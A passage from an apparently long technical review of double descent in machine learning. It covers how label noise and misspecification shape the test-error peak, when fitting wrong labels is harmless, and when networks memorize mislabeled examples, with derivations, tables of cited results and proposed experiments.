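L₀ is the average loss on an example after it is added to the training set, which is close to zero for an interpolating network. λ_min is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian. C depends on how wrong the network is about new examples and on how strongly its outputs respond to changes in its parameters. As d approaches n, λ_min goes to zero and the bound goes to infinity.

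The proof of that last step assumes squared-error loss, a single output, and n and d that grow in a fixed ratio. It also assumes that training has reached an optimum where the errors are small enough for one part of the Hessian to vanish. The gradients of the output at the start of training must behave like independent random vectors. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue of their covariance must stay within a constant factor of its starting value during training.

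The argument also uses only a first-order estimate of the effect of adding an example. This estimate is least reliable when one example moves the parameters a long way, as it does at the threshold. Singh and colleagues found a related weakness in ordinary least squares, where their first-order estimate of the effect of removing an example did not match the exact answer, but a second-order estimate did.

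Even if the assumptions hold, a lower bound can prove that the loss rises but not that it falls again. Singh and colleagues attribute the effect of label noise to C, which contains the smallest nonzero squared error on any new example, whereas the corresponding factor in the linear formula is the average squared label error, σ². The bound therefore gives a reason to expect a higher peak with noisier labels but doesn't predict how much higher.

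Their experiments support the link between curvature and the peak. They trained networks with two and three layers on a compact variant of MNIST for 5,000 epochs and computed every eigenvalue, which is feasible only for small networks. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue dropped toward zero at about the network size where test loss peaked. With K outputs and squared-error loss, this was near d = Kn, because each example has K targets.

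With cross-entropy loss, the peak was near d = n instead, and all the eigenvalues collapsed, not just the smallest. They collapsed partly because the curvature of cross-entropy vanishes as a network's predicted probabilities for its training labels approach 1. But larger networks also fit their labels without the same collapse, and Singh and colleagues leave open why it happens only around the threshold.

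## Can the peak appear without label noise?

Test error can peak even when every label is correct, at least in linear regression and other models simple enough to solve exactly. The question is still open for deep networks. Test error has peaked for several of them on benchmarks without added noise, but those benchmarks already contained some wrong labels. Some researchers conclude that noise drives the peak, while others think that noise is only one example of misspecification, meaning that the true relation between inputs and labels lies outside what the model can express.

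### The case for noise

The peak often disappears without label noise. Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits. Without added noise, test error kept falling through the interpolation threshold as the networks got wider. With 10% or 20% noise, it peaked at the threshold. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) reports the same contrast for networks that tell handwritten 3s from 5s. The plateau that ResNet18s showed on CIFAR-10 without added noise also fits this pattern.

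Gu and colleagues also link the second descent to label noise. Suppose a photograph of a dog is labeled "cat". On their account, a very large network still represents the photograph similarly to those of other dogs and fits the wrong label as an isolated exception. A new photograph of a dog then has a representation close to those of correctly labeled dogs, so the network classifies it correctly.

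They tested this with a nearest-neighbor vote. For each mislabeled training image, they found the correctly labeled images with the most similar representations in the network's last hidden layer, and took the majority class. On MNIST, the majority class was the true class for about 70% of mislabeled digits in networks approaching the threshold and for nearly 100% in much wider ones. Test accuracy rose over the same range. In five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, this percentage dipped before the threshold and then recovered, but only to about 60%.

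The results for ResNet18s contradicted the hypothesis, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. The score dropped to zero at the threshold and stayed there, because the most common label among the neighbors was now the wrong one. But their test error also fell again after its peak, so isolating the noisy examples in this way can't be necessary for a second descent.

In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) slightly altered mislabeled training images and checked the networks' predictions. Large networks kept predicting the wrong label over a wide region around each image, which is hard to reconcile with isolation even in convolutional networks. This doesn't strictly rule out isolation, since an altered photograph of a dog is much closer to the original than a photograph of another dog is. But they explain the second descent differently: large networks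 do badly near mislabeled images and fit the correctly labeled majority more smoothly, which lowers the average error.

The link between noise and the height of the peak is therefore much better established than this mechanism.

### Labels that only look random

Nakkiran and colleagues saw the strongest peaks with label noise, but they believe that the effect comes from misspecification. On their view, forcing a model at the threshold to fit a pattern that it can't express does the same damage as forcing it to fit wrong labels. They support this with a thought experiment in which the noise is pseudorandom, meaning that it follows a fixed rule that the networks being trained can't detect.

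A hash function could supply a fixed rule for assigning wrong labels. It turns an image's pixels into a number that looks random but is always the same for that image. With the number scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the rule would replace the label of any image whose number is below 0.15 with a wrong one that the hash also picks. If the test labels follow the same rule, a classifier that knows the rule can predict all of them, which no classifier could do with truly random noise. A network that can't learn the hash would have the same double descent curve with hashed noise as with random noise, so the peak can't depend on the labels being truly random.

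This part of the argument works if the whole procedure of training and testing, not just each finished classifier, cannot distinguish the labels from random ones. The two curves must then match, because any visible difference between them would distinguish the hash from real randomness. Cryptographers have functions that they believe no feasible computation can distinguish from random ones.

The thought experiment doesn't support the wider conclusion that label noise is merely a proxy for misspecification. A good hash is unlearnable at every network size, whereas most real patterns that a small network fails to learn are partly learnable, and a larger network learns more of them. The relabeled dogs also still have wrong labels, so someone who believes that wrong labels cause the peak can accept the thought experiment and add that the errors needn't be random. A counterexample needs a dataset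 in which every label is correct.

### Missing features in linear regression

Linear regression provides an example. Suppose a dog's age depends on the greyness of its muzzle and the wear on its teeth, but the model is given only muzzle greyness. Every owner reports the correct age. If tooth wear is unrelated to muzzle greyness, dogs with equally grey muzzles will differ in age because of tooth wear, and the model cannot distinguish those differences from owners' mistakes.

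Let X hold the features that the model sees and Z the ones that it doesn't, all independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The targets are

y = Xβ + Zθ + ε

The term Zθ has mean zero and variance ‖θ‖², and it is independent of X. The error formulas from the previous section require nothing more of label noise, so they still hold if σ² + ‖θ‖² takes the place of σ². Below the threshold, the error from estimating the weights becomes

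(σ² + ‖θ‖²)γ/(1 − γ)

where γ = d/n as before. Suppose that there is no label noise, so σ² = 0, and that the model sees half of a signal of total strength 1, so ‖θ‖² = 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the estimation error is 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. The model also misses the unseen half of the signal in each new dog, which adds 0.5 and brings the test error to 5. Always predicting the average age would give an error of 1.

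Each added feature moves some of the signal from Z to X, so this effective noise shrinks as the model grows. The table shows values calculated from the large-sample formulas for 400 equally important features, with a total signal strength of 1 and no label noise.

| Features in the model (d) | Unseen signal | Test error, n = 200 | Test error, n = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
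| 100 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.86 |
| 180 | 0.55 | 5.50 | 0.71 |
| 220 | 0.45 | 5.00 | 0.62 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 400 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

With 200 training examples, the error peaks around d = 200 and then falls to its lowest value at d = 400, even though every label is correct. With 800 examples there is no peak. The model includes all 400 relevant features long before it has enough parameters to interpolate, so there are no missing features to act as noise when it does.

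The equivalence is exact only because the features are independent. If dogs with grey muzzles also tend to have worn teeth, the model captures part of the effect of tooth wear through muzzle colour, and only the remainder acts as noise. If the model doesn't capture a curved relation to one of its input features, the part it misses depends on that feature and isn't independent noise, though it can still produce a peak.

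Errors in the inputs can have a similar effect. *Benign Overfitting and Noisy Features* (2020) derives a double descent curve for regression on noisy features. Below the threshold, misspecification and variance determine the excess error. Above it, the model is flexible enough that misspecification is negligible, and bias and variance determine the excess error.

### Which source of randomness is responsible?

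Random-feature models are one step closer to neural networks because they have a hidden layer, but its weights stay at their random starting values and training fits only the output weights. A prediction depends on the random starting weights (P), the sample of training inputs (X) and the label noise (ε).

Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, worked out how much variance comes from each source and how much comes from combinations of them. Their definitions for the starting weights and the inputs are

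V_P = Var(E[ŷ | P])

V_X = Var(E[ŷ | X])

V_PX = Var(E[ŷ | P, X]) − V_P − V_X

where ŷ is the prediction, and each term is an average over test inputs. V_P is the variance that remains between different starting weights after averaging over everything else, and V_X is the same for training inputs. V_PX is the interaction, the variance that the two explain together beyond what they explain separately.

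For example, suppose networks A and B have different starting weights and each trains on two datasets. For a dog aged 4, A predicts 6 after training on the first dataset and 2 after the second, while B predicts 2 and then 6. Each network's predictions average 4 across the datasets, so V_P is zero. The two networks' predictions also average 4 on each dataset, so V_X is zero. Every prediction is off by 2, so the total variance is 4, and all of it comes from the interaction between starting weights and dataset.

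Adlam and Pennington applied this to a random-feature model that learns a linear function of Gaussian inputs. With all three sources, the total variance is

V = V_P + V_X + V_PX + V_Xε + V_PXε

Without a ridge penalty, V_PX and V_PXε go to infinity at the threshold, while the other terms and the bias stay finite. V_PX doesn't depend on label noise, so test error diverges even when σ² = 0. V_PXε is proportional to σ², so noise makes the peak higher.

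d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, analyzed nearly the same model and appear to disagree. They attribute the peak to label noise and initialization and say that the variance from sampling the data stays finite. But they split the variance in a fixed order. In Adlam and Pennington's terms, their sampling variance is V_X, their initialization variance is V_P + V_PX, and their noise variance is V_Xε + V_PXε. The interaction therefore counts as initialization.

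The dog example shows how much the order matters. For a fixed dataset, the guesses vary with the starting weights, so the variance seems to come from initialization. But the guesses vary just as much with the dataset when the starting weights are fixed, so it also seems to come from sampling. An older convention counts only label noise as a source of variance, and therefore puts the interaction under bias. The papers agree that the diverging term exists without label noise, but disagree about what to call it.

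d'Ascoli and colleagues also explain why it exists. The random features are nonlinear, so a finite number of them can't reproduce the linear target exactly. The mismatch acts as what they call "deterministic noise", and the model overfits it at the threshold just as it overfits wrong labels. Beyond the threshold, the mismatch spreads over more features and averages out. This is the missing-feature result again in a different model. Their derivation uses a method from statistical physics that isn't rigorous, although it closely matched their simulations.

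Adlam and Pennington also show that averaging the predictions of k networks, trained on the same data from different starting weights, divides both diverging terms by k. Averaging therefore flattens the peak whether or not label noise caused it, so the earlier experiments in which averaging helped most near the threshold can't be used to determine whether label noise was the cause.

### Peaks on standard benchmarks

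Results for trained networks without added label noise are less consistent.

| Training data | Network and training | Peak in test error? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4,000 digits | One hidden layer | No | Gu and colleagues |
| MNIST, 4,000 digits | One hidden layer | Very small | Umar and colleagues |
| MNIST, 3s and 5s | Varying width | No | *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* |
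| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Adam, 4,000 epochs | Plateau | Nakkiran and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer CNN, SGD, 500,000 steps | No | Nakkiran and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer CNN, Adam, 4,000 epochs | Yes | Nakkiran and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer CNN, SGD, 200 epochs | Yes | Gu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 with Adam, five-layer CNN with SGD | Yes, in both | Nakkiran and colleagues |
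| CIFAR-100 | CNN, SGD, 4,000 epochs | Yes | Gamba and colleagues |

(A CNN is a convolutional network, and SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is another optimizer.)

Gu and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 peak to errors already present in the labels. They cite *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by Curtis Northcutt and colleagues (2021), as evidence that most common benchmarks contain such errors, and say that CIFAR-10 has proportionally more of them than MNIST. This would explain why their networks peaked on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST. But they give no error rates, and the cited paper's title refers to test sets, whereas a peak depends on errors in the training labels. CIFAR-10 is also a harder task than MNIST, so misspecification would explain the same difference.

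The results for five-layer networks count against this reply. All three series were trained on the same CIFAR-10 labels, with the same errors, yet only two peaked. Nakkiran and colleagues got a peak with Adam but not with SGD, while Gu and colleagues got one with SGD after a much shorter training run. Existing errors may still be necessary for a peak, but they aren't sufficient, and the training procedure also matters.

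CIFAR-100 gives the most consistent peaks. Gamba and colleagues suggest that this is because the dataset is complex and has few examples of each class. It has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. Annotators should also confuse its finer classes more easily, so the dataset may well combine a harder task with more label errors.

In another experiment, Gamba and colleagues changed 80% of the labels in 20 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes. Test error still peaked for the other 80 classes, but not for the corrupted ones. A peak can therefore appear outside the noisiest classes, but the experiment doesn't show what caused it, since test error on CIFAR-100 also peaks without added noise.

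Nakkiran and colleagues also found peaks in translation, with transformers trained on German–English and English–French sentence pairs. These peaks are weaker evidence than they appear that the peak can occur without label noise, because a German sentence usually has several good English translations and the training data typically record only one. The next word is therefore partly a matter of chance even if every translation is correct, and a model can overfit that chance as it would overfit label noise. A second weakness is that the researchers measured performance by perplexity, which is derived from cross-entropy loss and can rise through overconfidence alone.

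Gu later moved closer to the misspecification view in *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024), which attributes the peak to the complexity of the relationship between model and task. Label noise is then one of several things that make a task complex, and a simple task such as clean MNIST may not produce a peak. This account fits the benchmark results about as well as the noise explanation does.

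### An experiment to separate the explanations

Varying the amount of added label noise can't show whether the peak would appear without label noise. In the linear model, the estimation error at a given γ below the threshold is proportional to σ² + ‖θ‖². Adding label noise increases σ² but doesn't show how much of the original peak came from existing label errors and how much from ‖θ‖². A better experiment would keep every label correct and vary only the misspecification.

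Researchers could do this by letting a trained "teacher" network label a large collection of images. The task would be to reproduce the teacher's answers, so every label would be correct by definition. They would then train students of the same design at increasing widths, in two series:

- With few training images, students reach the interpolation threshold while they are still much narrower than the teacher and can't express its rule.
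- With many training images, students reach the threshold only when they are wider than the teacher.

If a peak requires wrong labels, neither series should have one. If misspecification is enough to cause a peak, the first series should have one and the second should not, like the n = 200 and n = 800 columns in the linear example. Repeating the second series with some labels changed at random would show whether label noise can produce a peak in this setup.

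However, training may never find the teacher's rule, even when the student is wide enough to express it. To check for this, researchers could train a student of each width on a practically unlimited supply of fresh images labeled by the teacher. The remaining error would measure how misspecified that student is in practice.

Arithmetic tasks such as those in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* would also work, because the correct answers are known exactly. In that study, some architectures couldn't fit all the noisy labels at any size tested, so researchers would need to choose networks that reach the threshold.

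A test on natural images would be less controlled but closer to practice. Researchers could have several annotators correct the training labels of CIFAR-100, then repeat the width sweep. If existing label errors cause the peak, it should shrink as the annotators correct more of them. The annotators should correct doubtful labels rather than discard the images, because removing hard images would also reduce misspecification.

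## What does fitting wrong labels cost in very large models?

A very large model can fit every wrong label and still predict well, but only if those labels hardly affect its predictions for new examples. The nearest-neighbor rule doesn't meet this condition. It fits every training label, including the wrong ones, because each training photograph is its own nearest neighbor. But it also gives each new photograph the label of the most similar training photograph, even when that label is wrong.

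Suppose the task is to tell dogs from cats, with symmetric noise at ρ = 0.2. With enough training data, the nearest neighbor of a new dog is almost always another dog. That dog has a 20% chance of being labeled "cat", so clean test error tends to 0.20 as the training set grows. If the test labels are equally noisy, the earlier formula gives a noisy test error of 0.32, compared with 0.20 for a perfect classifier.

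A majority vote among several neighbors does better. Clean error tends to 0.104 with three neighbors, 0.058 with five and 0.012 with eleven. It tends to zero if the number of neighbors keeps growing while its share of the training set shrinks to zero. However, the vote also overrules wrong labels on the training photographs, so this rule no longer interpolates.

### Stored and expressed noise

A model can interpolate its training data and still benefit from majority voting on new inputs. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) gives a deliberately simple example called memorize-and-smooth. The model stores the training set in a look-up table and returns the recorded label for any input in the table. For any other input, it takes a majority vote among the training examples that share the one feature relevant to the label. New inputs almost never match a training input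 exactly, so the model almost always uses the vote to label them.

Nikolaou describes the difference between this model and the nearest-neighbor rule in terms of storage and expression. Storage is the information that a trained model keeps about its training labels, beyond what the training inputs already reveal. Anyone can recover all the labels from an interpolating model by running it on its training inputs, so every interpolator stores the same amount. For two classes with symmetric noise, that is

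−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per example, or 0.72 bits at ρ = 0.2.

Expression measures how much the training sample affects predictions for new inputs. Imagine training the same kind of model on many fresh training sets and asking all of the resulting models about one new photograph. If q_k is the share that predict class k, the expressed information is

V = −Σ q_k log₂ q_k

V is zero if all the models agree. With the nearest-neighbor rule, 20% of the models would label a new dog as a cat, so V is 0.72 bits, the same amount the rule stores per example.

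Nikolaou compared five interpolators on 4,096 examples from an artificial task. One feature determined the correct label, 16 others were irrelevant, and 15% of labels were wrong on average. All five models fitted 99.9% of the training labels. The table shows how much each model's error on noisy test labels exceeded that of a perfect classifier.

| Model | Expressed information (bits) | Excess error |
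|---|---|---|
| Memorize-and-smooth | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 0.131 |

The random forest does well because it averages many trees. Each tree memorizes wrong labels, but the errors mostly cancel for new inputs.

With two classes, the link between expression and error is exact. If retrained models most often give the correct answer for an input, the clean error on that input is the probability that a retrained model gives the other answer. That probability also determines V.

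Expressed information is therefore close to variance in different units, as Nikolaou acknowledges. It also counts variation due to the choice of training inputs and the random seed, not just wrong labels. It describes harmless interpolation but doesn't explain which models will achieve it. Its practical advantage is that researchers can estimate it without correct labels, by training a model on each half of a dataset and counting how often the two disagree. On 15 datasets with label noise, choosing models this way came 60% closer to the best available choice than choosing them with held-out labels. The method is less reliable when the models' most common answer is wrong, which can happen with asymmetric noise or models that underfit.

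### When linear regression absorbs noise harmlessly

In linear regression, even the best possible interpolator pays something for fitting noise. Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, calculate the minimum. They imagine an interpolator that knows the true weights β but still has to reproduce every noisy target. Its weights β̂ must satisfy

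x_i · (β̂ − β) = ε_i

for every training example, where x_i holds the example's features and ε_i is its label error.

For independent features with variance 1, x_i has a squared length of about d. The smallest change in the weights that produces the error ε_i therefore has a squared length of about ε_i²/d. When d is much larger than n, the training examples are nearly perpendicular to one another, so these costs add up to about

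σ²n/d

For Gaussian features, the exact average is σ²n/(d − n − 1), which is also the noise term in the earlier fine-tuning formula. In that setting, the minimum-norm interpolator fits the noise as cheaply as any interpolator can. (The printed corollaries add a further σ², which doesn't follow from the proof. It seems to be the test noise that the definition of error has already subtracted.)

The cost therefore vanishes only if d grows faster than n.

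A model can still predict poorly when fitting the noise adds little error. In the earlier regression table, the noise added only 0.03 to the excess error at d = 10n, but the total was 0.93 because the minimum-norm fit recovered so little of the signal. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when a minimum-norm interpolator can both recover the signal and absorb the noise.

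The answer depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along the principal directions. After setting aside the k strongest directions, Bartlett and colleagues measure the size of the remainder in two ways:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)² / Σ_{i>k} λ_i²

If the remaining directions all have equal variance, both formulas simply count them. If a few directions dominate, both give a smaller number. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a fixed multiple of n. Up to constant factors, the noise then adds

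σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*})

The k*/n term is the usual error from estimating k* weights from n noisy examples. The n/R term is the error from using the weak directions to fit the remaining noise, and it is small only when there are far more weak directions than training examples. For the model to preserve the signal as well, the total variance divided by the largest variance (r₀) must be small compared with n.

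For example, suppose 1,000 dogs have ten useful measurements with variance 1 and 100,000 faint, irrelevant ones with variance 0.0001. The noise adds about σ²(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.02σ² to the error on new dogs. The useful weights are about 1% too small, because the faint measurements act like a weak ridge penalty. Each training dog has an almost unique combination of faint measurements, which the model uses to reproduce that dog's misreported age. A new dog has a different combination, so the misreported age hardly affects the model's prediction for it. With 2,000 faint measurements, the n/R term would be 0.5 instead of 0.01.

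These conditions are restrictive if the inputs have infinitely many dimensions and a fixed distribution, because the variances must then shrink only just fast enough for their sum to be finite. A wider range of variance patterns meets the conditions when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than n. The theorem also assumes that the inputs are combinations of independent components. This isn't true even of very wide neural networks that behave like linear models, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to deep networks.

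The harm from fitting wrong labels also depends on the interpolator. Muthukumar and colleagues show that interpolators that favor a small number of features, such as the one that minimizes the sum of absolute weights, overfit noise. They recommend using a method that favors few features to find the signal, then spreading the leftover noise over many features. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) reports that the minimum-absolute-weight interpolator can be harmless or harmful depending on whether the data are Gaussian.

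In *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, Werner (2026) tested much larger errors by adding 100 to 10% to 50% of the targets in training sets of 50 examples. With enough features, the minimum-norm interpolator predicted clean targets better than methods designed to resist outliers. But it can beat those methods and still predict poorly, since with 3,000 independent features it keeps on average less than 2% of each true weight.

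Interpolation that is harmless on average may still leave a model vulnerable to adversarial attacks. A model can confine a wrong label to a tiny region around its training example, where new inputs rarely fall, but an adversary who can alter inputs slightly may be able to push them into that region. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error under such attacks for models that interpolate or nearly do so.

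### Why interpolation hurts on some image datasets

Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, found that interpolation was harmless on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. A ResNet18 fitted all of CIFAR-10 without any rise in validation loss. When they trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet for 500 epochs instead of the usual 90, its validation loss fell and then rose as it fitted more of the training set.

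They point to two differences between ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ImageNet has known labeling problems, including photographs that fit several classes but have only one label. It also has about a million images, so a network with roughly ten million parameters has about ten parameters per image, compared with about 200 per image on CIFAR-10.

Their theory covers a linear classifier and two classes, each a Gaussian cloud of points, with γ = d/n fixed above 1. Without label noise, the interpolating classifier's error shrinks toward zero as n grows. With noise, its clean error always stays above

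min{0.023, (ρ/(Cγ)) exp(−Cγ/ρ)}

where C is an unspecified constant. This floor doesn't depend on n. It depends on γ/ρ, which is the number of parameters per wrong label, and falls quickly as that number rises. Stopping early avoids the floor, and the error again shrinks toward zero.

Without a value for C, the formula can't show whether this effect is large enough to explain the ImageNet result. The comparison is also weaker because ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and because validation loss can rise from overconfidence alone.

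Experiments on CIFAR-10 alone give better evidence. When Wen and colleagues added wrong labels, validation accuracy rose during training and then fell sharply. At ρ = 0.2, wider networks finished with higher accuracy, but accuracy at the best epoch hardly changed with width. The extra parameters therefore reduced the damage from fitting wrong labels but didn't make the networks better at the task.

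### When wider networks get worse again

Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found that more width can also be harmful. With enough label noise relative to the number of training examples, test loss fell, rose and fell again as width increased, as in double descent, then rose again in the widest networks. They call this late rise the "final ascent". In some settings, test loss fell and rose only once.

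They explain it with a linear random-feature model that has a ridge penalty. For D input features and many more training examples than features, the key quantity is

κ = σ²D/n

The variance due to label noise increases with width and approaches κ. When κ is large enough, this increase eventually outweighs the fall in bias.

Their formula suggests that the ascent in this model comes from keeping the ridge penalty fixed. As the network widens, the same penalty has less effect, and the noise variance approaches κ whatever the penalty's value. A stronger penalty lowers the error at moderate widths but not in the limit, so it makes the ascent steeper, as Xue and colleagues observed. If the penalty grew in proportion to width, a very wide network would approach ridge regression on the original inputs, which, with the right penalty, has the lowest average error of any method in this setup. For κ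 = 0.5, the error at infinite width is 0.5 with a fixed penalty and 0.33 with the best penalty that grows with width. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

Their experiments on real images also held the penalty constant as width changed. Networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with 20% label noise showed ordinary double descent at a weight decay of 0.0005 and a final ascent at 0.001. These experiments therefore don't show whether tuning weight decay separately for each width would remove the ascent.

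More training data helped. At 60% noise, test loss rose again when they used a twentieth of CIFAR-10 but not a fifth. The type of noise also mattered. On the full dataset with a weight decay of 0.0005, 30% asymmetric noise was enough to cause a final ascent, but 40% symmetric noise wasn't. This is consistent with Wen and colleagues' finding that width helped at 20% noise.

Xue and colleagues also removed weights at random before training, which reduced the number of trainable weights without making the networks narrower. At 40% noise on CIFAR-10, these networks had a lower test loss than full networks. Their best loss was also lower than any reached by adjusting weight decay alone.

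### When memorizing helps

Failing to fit unusual training examples can also raise test error, because some of those examples are labeled correctly. If a training set contains only one photograph of a hairless dog, a model that doesn't fit it may misclassify every hairless dog in later photographs. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2020) formalizes this by treating the data as a mixture of many subgroups, some of them very rare. If a subgroup appears only once in the training set, failing to fit that example raises expected test error in proportion to how common the subgroup is likely to be. Each of these subgroups may account for only about 1/n of future examples, where n is the number of training examples, but there can be many such subgroups.

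The noise rate ρ determines whether memorizing such an example helps. A model that memorizes the label and applies it to the whole subgroup will be right with probability 1 − ρ. If its best guess without the label is right with probability q, memorizing helps when 1 − ρ > q. At ρ = 0.15, memorizing gives 85% accuracy, which is much better than a random guess among ten classes but worse than a guess based on other dogs that is right 95% of the time.

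A mislabeled photograph of a common breed can look much like a correctly labeled photograph of a rare one, so the model can't always memorize the second without also memorizing the first. Memorizing a correct label also helps only if the model applies it to similar photographs. Memorize-and-smooth would fit the hairless dog's label but never apply it to another hairless dog, so memorizing it would bring no benefit.

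Failing to fit the training labels exactly can also make predictions worse when the data has no rare subgroups. In *Memorize to Generalize*, Chen Cheng, John Duchi and Rohith Kuditipudi (2022) studied linear regression with more parameters than examples. They proved that when the noise level σ² is small, any method whose training error exceeds a constant times σ⁴ predicts worse than the best available method. The best method's training error must therefore be far below the noise level.

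Ridge regression shows why. The table compares the best ridge penalty with interpolation and with a stronger penalty that leaves a training error of exactly σ². It uses the formulas from the earlier regression example, with d = 2n, r² = 1 and true weights pointing in a random direction.

| Noise variance σ² | Training error, best ridge | Excess error, best ridge | Excess error, interpolation | Excess error, training error held at σ² |
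|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0.521 |
| 0.25 | 0.070 | 0.640 | 0.750 | 0.685 |
| 1 | 0.562 | 0.781 | 1.500 | 0.819 |

At σ² = 0.01, the best ridge fit has a training error fifty times smaller than the noise variance. Interpolation adds only 0.0004 to the lowest possible excess error, while holding training error at the noise level adds 0.011, because the stronger penalty removes more signal than noise. At σ² = 0.25, interpolation adds 0.110, more than the 0.045 added by holding training error at the noise level. At σ² = 1, the figures are 0.719 and 0.038, and the interpolating model does worse than one that always predicts zero.

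## When and where do networks memorize wrong labels?

Networks usually memorize wrong labels only after learning the patterns that the correct labels share. No single layer holds the memorized labels. Even when a network has fitted a wrong label perfectly, researchers can sometimes recover the correct answer from its middle layers or its weights.

### Patterns first, exceptions later

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that deep networks can fit training sets in which every label is random. The same networks predict well after training on real labels, so a lack of capacity to memorize can't explain why they predict well. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), by Devansh Arpit and colleagues, gave part of an explanation when it found that networks learn regular patterns before they fit the exceptions.

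In the earlier regression on two dogs, gradient descent learned the strong direction long before the weak one. Networks may fit correct labels before wrong ones for a similar reason. Correctly labeled photographs of dogs push the weights in similar directions, so their effects add up. Each mislabeled photograph pushes the weights in its own direction, so the network takes much longer to fit it.

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured this order on MNIST. They trained networks with two hidden layers for 200 epochs, in batches of 256 digits, and ran each noise rate with ten random seeds. The noise was symmetric, and the replacement label was always wrong. After every epoch, they counted how many mislabeled training digits the network assigned to their correct class and how many to the wrong class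 they were labeled with.

| Noise rate | Mislabeled digits classified correctly at epoch 5 | Epoch when half were memorized | Best clean test accuracy | Clean test accuracy at epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 18 | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 20 | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 21 | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 23 | 86.3% | 20.0% |

At epoch 5, the networks gave at most 3% of the mislabeled digits their recorded label. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, and memorization passed 10% around epochs 10 to 12. Several methods for finding wrong labels rely on this delay. Predictions did not always change directly from the correct label to the recorded one. At 80% noise, around epoch 16, the networks gave 36% of the mislabeled digits a label that was neither.

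The final accuracies are close to 1 − ρ, the accuracy of the nearest-neighbor rule with plenty of data. These networks therefore applied memorized labels to new digits almost as often as that rule does, even though they had about eleven parameters per training digit. By the end, they had memorized 96% to 98% of the wrong labels, so they were not quite interpolating.

Baygorrea and Gomes repeated the experiment with other optimizer settings and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Averaged over the four noise rates, accuracy was 36 to 40 percentage points lower at the end of training than at the best epoch. All of these runs used the same small architecture and synthetic noise, so the exact epochs won't apply to other networks.

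### Memorization and chance

A network can predict a mislabeled example's wrong label without having memorized it. Baygorrea and Gomes show this with noise that changes a digit's label to the next digit, so a mislabeled 3 is always labeled 4. At a noise rate of 40%, the network matched 21.0% of the wrong labels after one epoch, but it also classified many correctly labeled 3s as 4s. It would have matched 19.4% even if its predictions had been unrelated to which digits were mislabeled.

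Their correction for chance is

(M − M₀)/(1 − M₀)

where M is the share of wrong labels that the network reproduces and M₀ is the share expected by chance. Here that gives (0.210 − 0.194)/(1 − 0.194), or about 2%. Without the correction, memorization seems to reach 10% at epoch 1.8 on average, and with it at epoch 6.9.

The opposite error is also possible. A network could call every dog mislabeled "cat" a ship, and every dog mislabeled "ship" a cat. It would never reproduce a wrong label, yet its predictions would depend entirely on the wrong labels. To catch such cases, Baygorrea and Gomes also measured how much a prediction reveals about the recorded label once the true class is known, as a fraction of the most it could reveal. On the training digits, this fraction rose in step with M and ended between 0.86 and 0.94, so networks that depended on wrong labels were mostly reproducing them.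 The fraction stayed near zero on test digits with freshly drawn wrong labels, because the networks had never seen those labels.

### Can wrong labels come first?

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* reports the reverse order, with networks fitting wrong answers faster than correct ones in the earliest epochs. Its main task is addition modulo 113, in which totals start again from 0 on reaching 113. Two-layer networks learned from half of all possible pairs of numbers, some of which had wrong answers. The gap in speed was larger at lower noise rates, and the order was the same with several optimizers.

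These networks used full-batch training, in which every update is computed from the entire training set. The paper's explanation starts from that. Let g_c be the gradient of the total loss on the n_c correctly labeled examples, and g_n the gradient on the n_n mislabeled ones. An update changes the parameters by −η(g_c + g_n), so for a small learning rate η the loss per example falls by about

η g_c·(g_c + g_n)/n_c for correct labels

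η g_n·(g_c + g_n)/n_n for wrong labels

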